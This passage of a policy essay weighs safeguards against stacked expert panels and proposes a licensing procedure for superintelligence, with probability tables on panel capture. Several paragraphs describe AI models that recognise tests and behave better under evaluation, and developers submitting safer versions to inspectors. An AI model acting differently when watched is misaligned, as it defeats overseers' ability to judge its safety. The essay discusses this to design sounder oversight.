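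Two environmental groups sued, and in December 2025 the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The department had already disbanded the working group. The plaintiffs asked the court to set aside the department's unlawful actions (Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026). On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young declared that the 1972 law had applied to the working group, but he accepted the release of its records as the remedy for keeping the public uninformed (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). By then the report had been circulating for six months. A duty of balance offers little protection if a body can publish first and only has to release its records afterwards.

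### Drawing members by lot

If members are chosen at random from a list of qualified experts, nobody can pick the sympathetic ones. Science agencies have rarely tried this for panels that judge safety, so the best evidence comes from courts. American federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, but in some towns in Texas nearly every case went to a single judge. Litigants who wanted that judge got around random assignment by filing their cases there.

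When a panel is drawn by lot, no one can pick its members directly, but whoever writes the list of eligible experts still has most of that power. Chance can also change the result. Suppose 85% of a large pool of experts would call a technology safe and the law requires 90%. The pool as a whole would fail the test, but a random panel of 20 would produce the necessary 18 votes about 40% of the time. An official who could discard up to two panels and redraw each time would succeed 79% of the time. A law that uses a lot should therefore require a single public draw and a large panel.

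### Paying for evidence through a shared fund

A fair panel can still reach the wrong answer if one side has chosen the evidence. One remedy is for industry to pay for research without choosing the researchers. Since 1980, the EPA and the makers of cars and engines have funded the Health Effects Institute in roughly equal shares. The institute selects the studies and reviews them independently.

Its best-known project reanalysed Harvard's Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 the Harvard team reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set strict limits on fine particles in 1997, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality,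 so it gave the data to the institute instead. Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led a new team, which checked the records and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 it reported an increase of 28%, close to the original result.

Industry had paid half the institute's costs, so the result was hard to dismiss as the work of environmentalists. But demands for data continued after the reanalysis. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data the public couldn't examine, which would have disadvantaged Six Cities again. A court threw out the rule within weeks. Requiring open data normally guards against selective evidence, but this rule would have discounted sound evidence.

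A shared fund also depends on its sponsors. Either sponsor can threaten to withdraw, and researchers who know this may avoid the questions most likely to anger one of them. An automatic levy on developers would make withdrawing harder, though a legislature could still cut the levy.

### Agreeing on the test before seeing the result

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and methods before they collect data, so they can't pick whichever result looks best. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials funded by the US heart institute. Before 2000, 57% reported a significant benefit. After that year, when researchers had to register their main outcome, 8% did. Other practices changed too, but a drop that large suggests many earlier successes depended on choices researchers made after collecting the data.

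Researchers can register a study plan and then ignore it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Registration works only if someone compares the paper with the plan. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media firms can also game registration by trying many study designs in private and publicly declaring only the one they expect to give the result they want. A developer could do the same with safety tests, or train its model on a test once the questions were public. An independent body should therefore write the test and keep the questions secret until it has finished testing.

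In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what each possible result would mean. This makes it harder for either side to choose a lenient test, or to reject a fair one afterwards. But it doesn't reliably produce agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. The best question they found that could be settled by 2030 would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point.

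That result is discouraging for a consensus condition, because these people failed to agree even after discussing the evidence at length, and apparently nobody had paid them to disagree. However, the exercise showed that much of the dispute concerned the longer term, which a panel would want to know before ordering more short-term tests. A participant who wanted delay could exploit the method by rejecting every design, so an arbiter needs the power to choose one.

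### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a dispute would present evidence and cross-examine one another before judges from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. The judges would rule only on facts, and politicians would decide what to do about them. Separating these roles would have made it harder to pass off a value judgement as a scientific finding. The court would also have improved on the Philippine hearing about Golden Rice, where the judges were lawyers. A presidential task force recommended an experiment in 1976, but no government created a permanent court.

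The FDA tried something close to a science court for the sweetener aspartame. In 1980 a board of three scientists heard the company and its critics. The board rejected the claim that aspartame would cause brain damage, but advised the agency to withhold approval until further studies settled whether it caused brain tumours in rats. A new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board in 1981 and approved the sweetener. He had the legal power to do this and gave scientific reasons, but a science court has little effect if an official who dislikes its verdict can overrule it.

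Separating facts from values can also fail at the start, because the parties may fight over which questions are factual. An opponent whose real objection is ethical has no reason to accept a court that can't consider it. Cross-examination also rewards skilled advocates, and a large company can afford better ones.

### Protected access to AI models

Outside experts can judge an AI system only if they can test it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. Such a promise protects researchers who already have access, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models, and a company could withdraw the promise.

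Companies that voluntarily give researchers access can later withdraw it, as some social media companies have. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that most platforms gave researchers extensive access to data in the mid-2010s. X ended its free access in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

A company can also change its product while outsiders are studying it. In Meta's study of the 2020 election with academics, some Facebook users saw posts in chronological order, while a comparison group kept the usual algorithm. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily altered that algorithm to reduce misinformation around the election. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual, which may have made the normal algorithm look less harmful than it was. Meta had announced the emergency measures publicly, so it wasn't necessarily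 trying to mislead anyone. But a developer could deliberately produce the same effect by giving evaluators a safer version than the one it uses.

Inspectors could choose a version of the model at random from the developer's servers, so that the developer cannot submit one prepared for the test. This would not help with models that behave better when they recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance. Volkswagen had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model may acquire this ability without anyone intending it.

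### Fixed criteria and written dissents

Fixing the criteria for approval in advance stops opponents from raising the standard each time someone meets it. The FDA does a version of this for drug companies by agreeing to a trial's design beforehand, and it must keep to the agreement unless a substantial scientific issue emerges. Amarin, the maker of a fish-oil drug, had such an agreement for a trial that measured blood fats. The trial succeeded, but in 2013 the FDA cancelled the agreement because other studies had cast doubt on whether lowering those fats prevented heart attacks.

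After the experience with heart-rhythm drugs, the FDA had good reason to distrust an indirect measure. But Amarin had passed the agreed test and still failed, and to an applicant that seems like a moved standard. Without the exception, the FDA would have had to act on a measure it no longer believed in. But the exception also gives opponents a reason to raise new doubts after the criteria are set. A reasonable compromise is to let a panel change the criteria only when it cites evidence that didn't exist when it set them.

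Written dissents help readers tell a sound objection from a bad one, and dissent can also improve a group's decision. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave small groups a hiring problem in which each member held different information. Groups whose members initially disagreed found the best candidate more often, even if nobody had preferred that candidate at the start. But a signed dissent can expose its author to retaliation, and a campaign can quote a weak one as proof that the science is unsettled. Asking dissenters what evidence would change their minds makes weak dissents easier to spot. Their answers shouldn't be grounds for removing them, because an honest answer may be that no available evidence would be enough.

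### Reviews and deadlines

Scheduled reviews keep a decision from staying in force after its evidence is out of date. US law requires the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency often misses this deadline, but outsiders can sue, and the 1997 limits on fine particles followed a lawsuit by the American Lung Association. The whaling moratorium also had a review date, but no court could make the International Whaling Commission act on what its scientists found.

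A deadline is stronger if the law says what happens when it passes. Under a 1938 US law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in Europe. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval.

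Kelsey used the review clock to delay a decision, as someone trying to block approval would, and she was right. Her case is a strong argument against letting a ban on a potentially catastrophic technology expire because experts ran out of time. Even a deadline without automatic approval can rush reviewers. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

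A deadline is safer if it returns the question to legislators. From 1988 to 2005, independent commissions drew up lists of American military bases to close, after a decade in which Congress had closed no major base. Members could accept or reject each list but not amend it, so they couldn't quietly remove a base in their own district. Congress rejected none of the five lists. Closing bases is much less divisive than superintelligence, but the procedure shows that a legislature can commit itself to answering a question it would rather avoid.

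### A design for a superintelligence condition

A condition combining these safeguards might work as follows. Superintelligence stays illegal by default, but a developer may apply for a licence to train one specified system at an inspected site. An expert panel judges only whether the system would remain under its operators' control for the length of the licence, and members vote "yes" only if they are at least 99% confident. Inspectors and legislators judge whether companies would follow the rules and whether the benefits justify the risk.

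National science academies compile a pool of about 400 experts from several fields before anyone applies. Employees and shareholders of AI developers testify under legal protection but don't vote. Staff of groups that campaign for or against the ban don't vote either. No donor's grantees may make up more than 10% of the pool. Officials draw a panel of 40 from the pool in public, and only once. At least 30 of the panel must answer "yes".

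A levy on developers funds the tests through an institute they don't control. Two teams with opposing views propose tests, an arbiter decides the test plan, and the institute registers it. Inspectors choose which version of the model to test. Dissenters give their reasons in writing, and the panel has 18 months to report.

If 30 members say yes, the legislature must accept or reject the licence without amendments within 90 days. If it doesn't vote, the ban stays. If two panels in a row fall short of 30, the legislature must hold a recorded vote on whether to keep the ban, and on what grounds. Anyone who wants to challenge the pool in court must do so before the draw, and the previous pool serves until the court has ruled.

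The table tests the panel against both kinds of attack, with honest experts as accurate as in the earlier model.

| Share of the pool that one side controls | Chance of approving an unsafe system if developers control that share | Chance of approving a safe system if opponents control that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under one in a million | 98% |
| 20% | Under one in a million | 64% |
| 30% | About one in 15,000 | 17% |
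| 50% | 3.5% | Under 0.1% |

### An industry that wants a yes

Developers would gain little by recruiting experts, because employees can't vote and even winning over half the pool would rarely secure approval. They would gain more by influencing the evidence. If a flawed test led 90% of honest experts to call an unsafe system safe, the panel would approve it more than 99% of the time, even with no captured members.

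The 99% standard limits what a developer could gain from a test that the experts know is lenient. In the earlier example, judges who needed 50% confidence accepted a test that passed about 43% of unsafe systems, but judges who needed 99% would accept one only if it passed no more than about 0.4%. The standard doesn't help if the experts don't know the test is lenient, for instance because the model recognised that it was being tested. The opposing teams might notice, but they would be testing the same model with similar methods.

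Developers could also lobby, using the vote scheduled after two failed panels to argue that the experts were hopelessly divided and that Congress or Parliament should lift the ban itself. Or they could avoid the panel by building a system that fell just outside the legal definition.

### Opponents who want a permanent no

Opponents have an easier task inside the panel, because controlling 30% of the pool would usually block a safe system. The limit on each donor's grantees makes this harder, but the grantees of several donors with similar views could together exceed 10%. The limit also keeps out some of the people outside the companies who know most about AI safety, because a few donors fund many of them.

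Other tactics would mostly fail. Opponents couldn't demand new tests after seeing the results, halt the panel's work with a late lawsuit, or cut off its funding by holding up its annual budget. They could still persuade the legislature to refuse a licence that the panel supported. The design deliberately allows this, because voters may object to superintelligence for reasons that no safety test addresses. Legislators would have to refuse in a recorded vote, and couldn't claim that they were waiting for the science.

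### Weaknesses that remain

The academies decide who enters the pool, so anyone who captured them would capture the panel more easily than the table suggests. A government could also change the law that protects the academies' role, much as American officials rewrote the rules for their own committees. A licence would concentrate the most advanced systems in a few inspected sites. The design binds only the country that adopts it.

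Honest doubt among experts is harder to deal with than any of the attacks. If only 70% of honest experts could reach 99% confidence in a system that was safe, the panel would approve it 31% of the time, even with nobody trying to block it. Further tests on weaker systems might not persuade the others. After two panels had failed to approve the system, the question would go back to legislators, who would have to decide whether to allow a superintelligence without the expert agreement that the law was supposed to provide.
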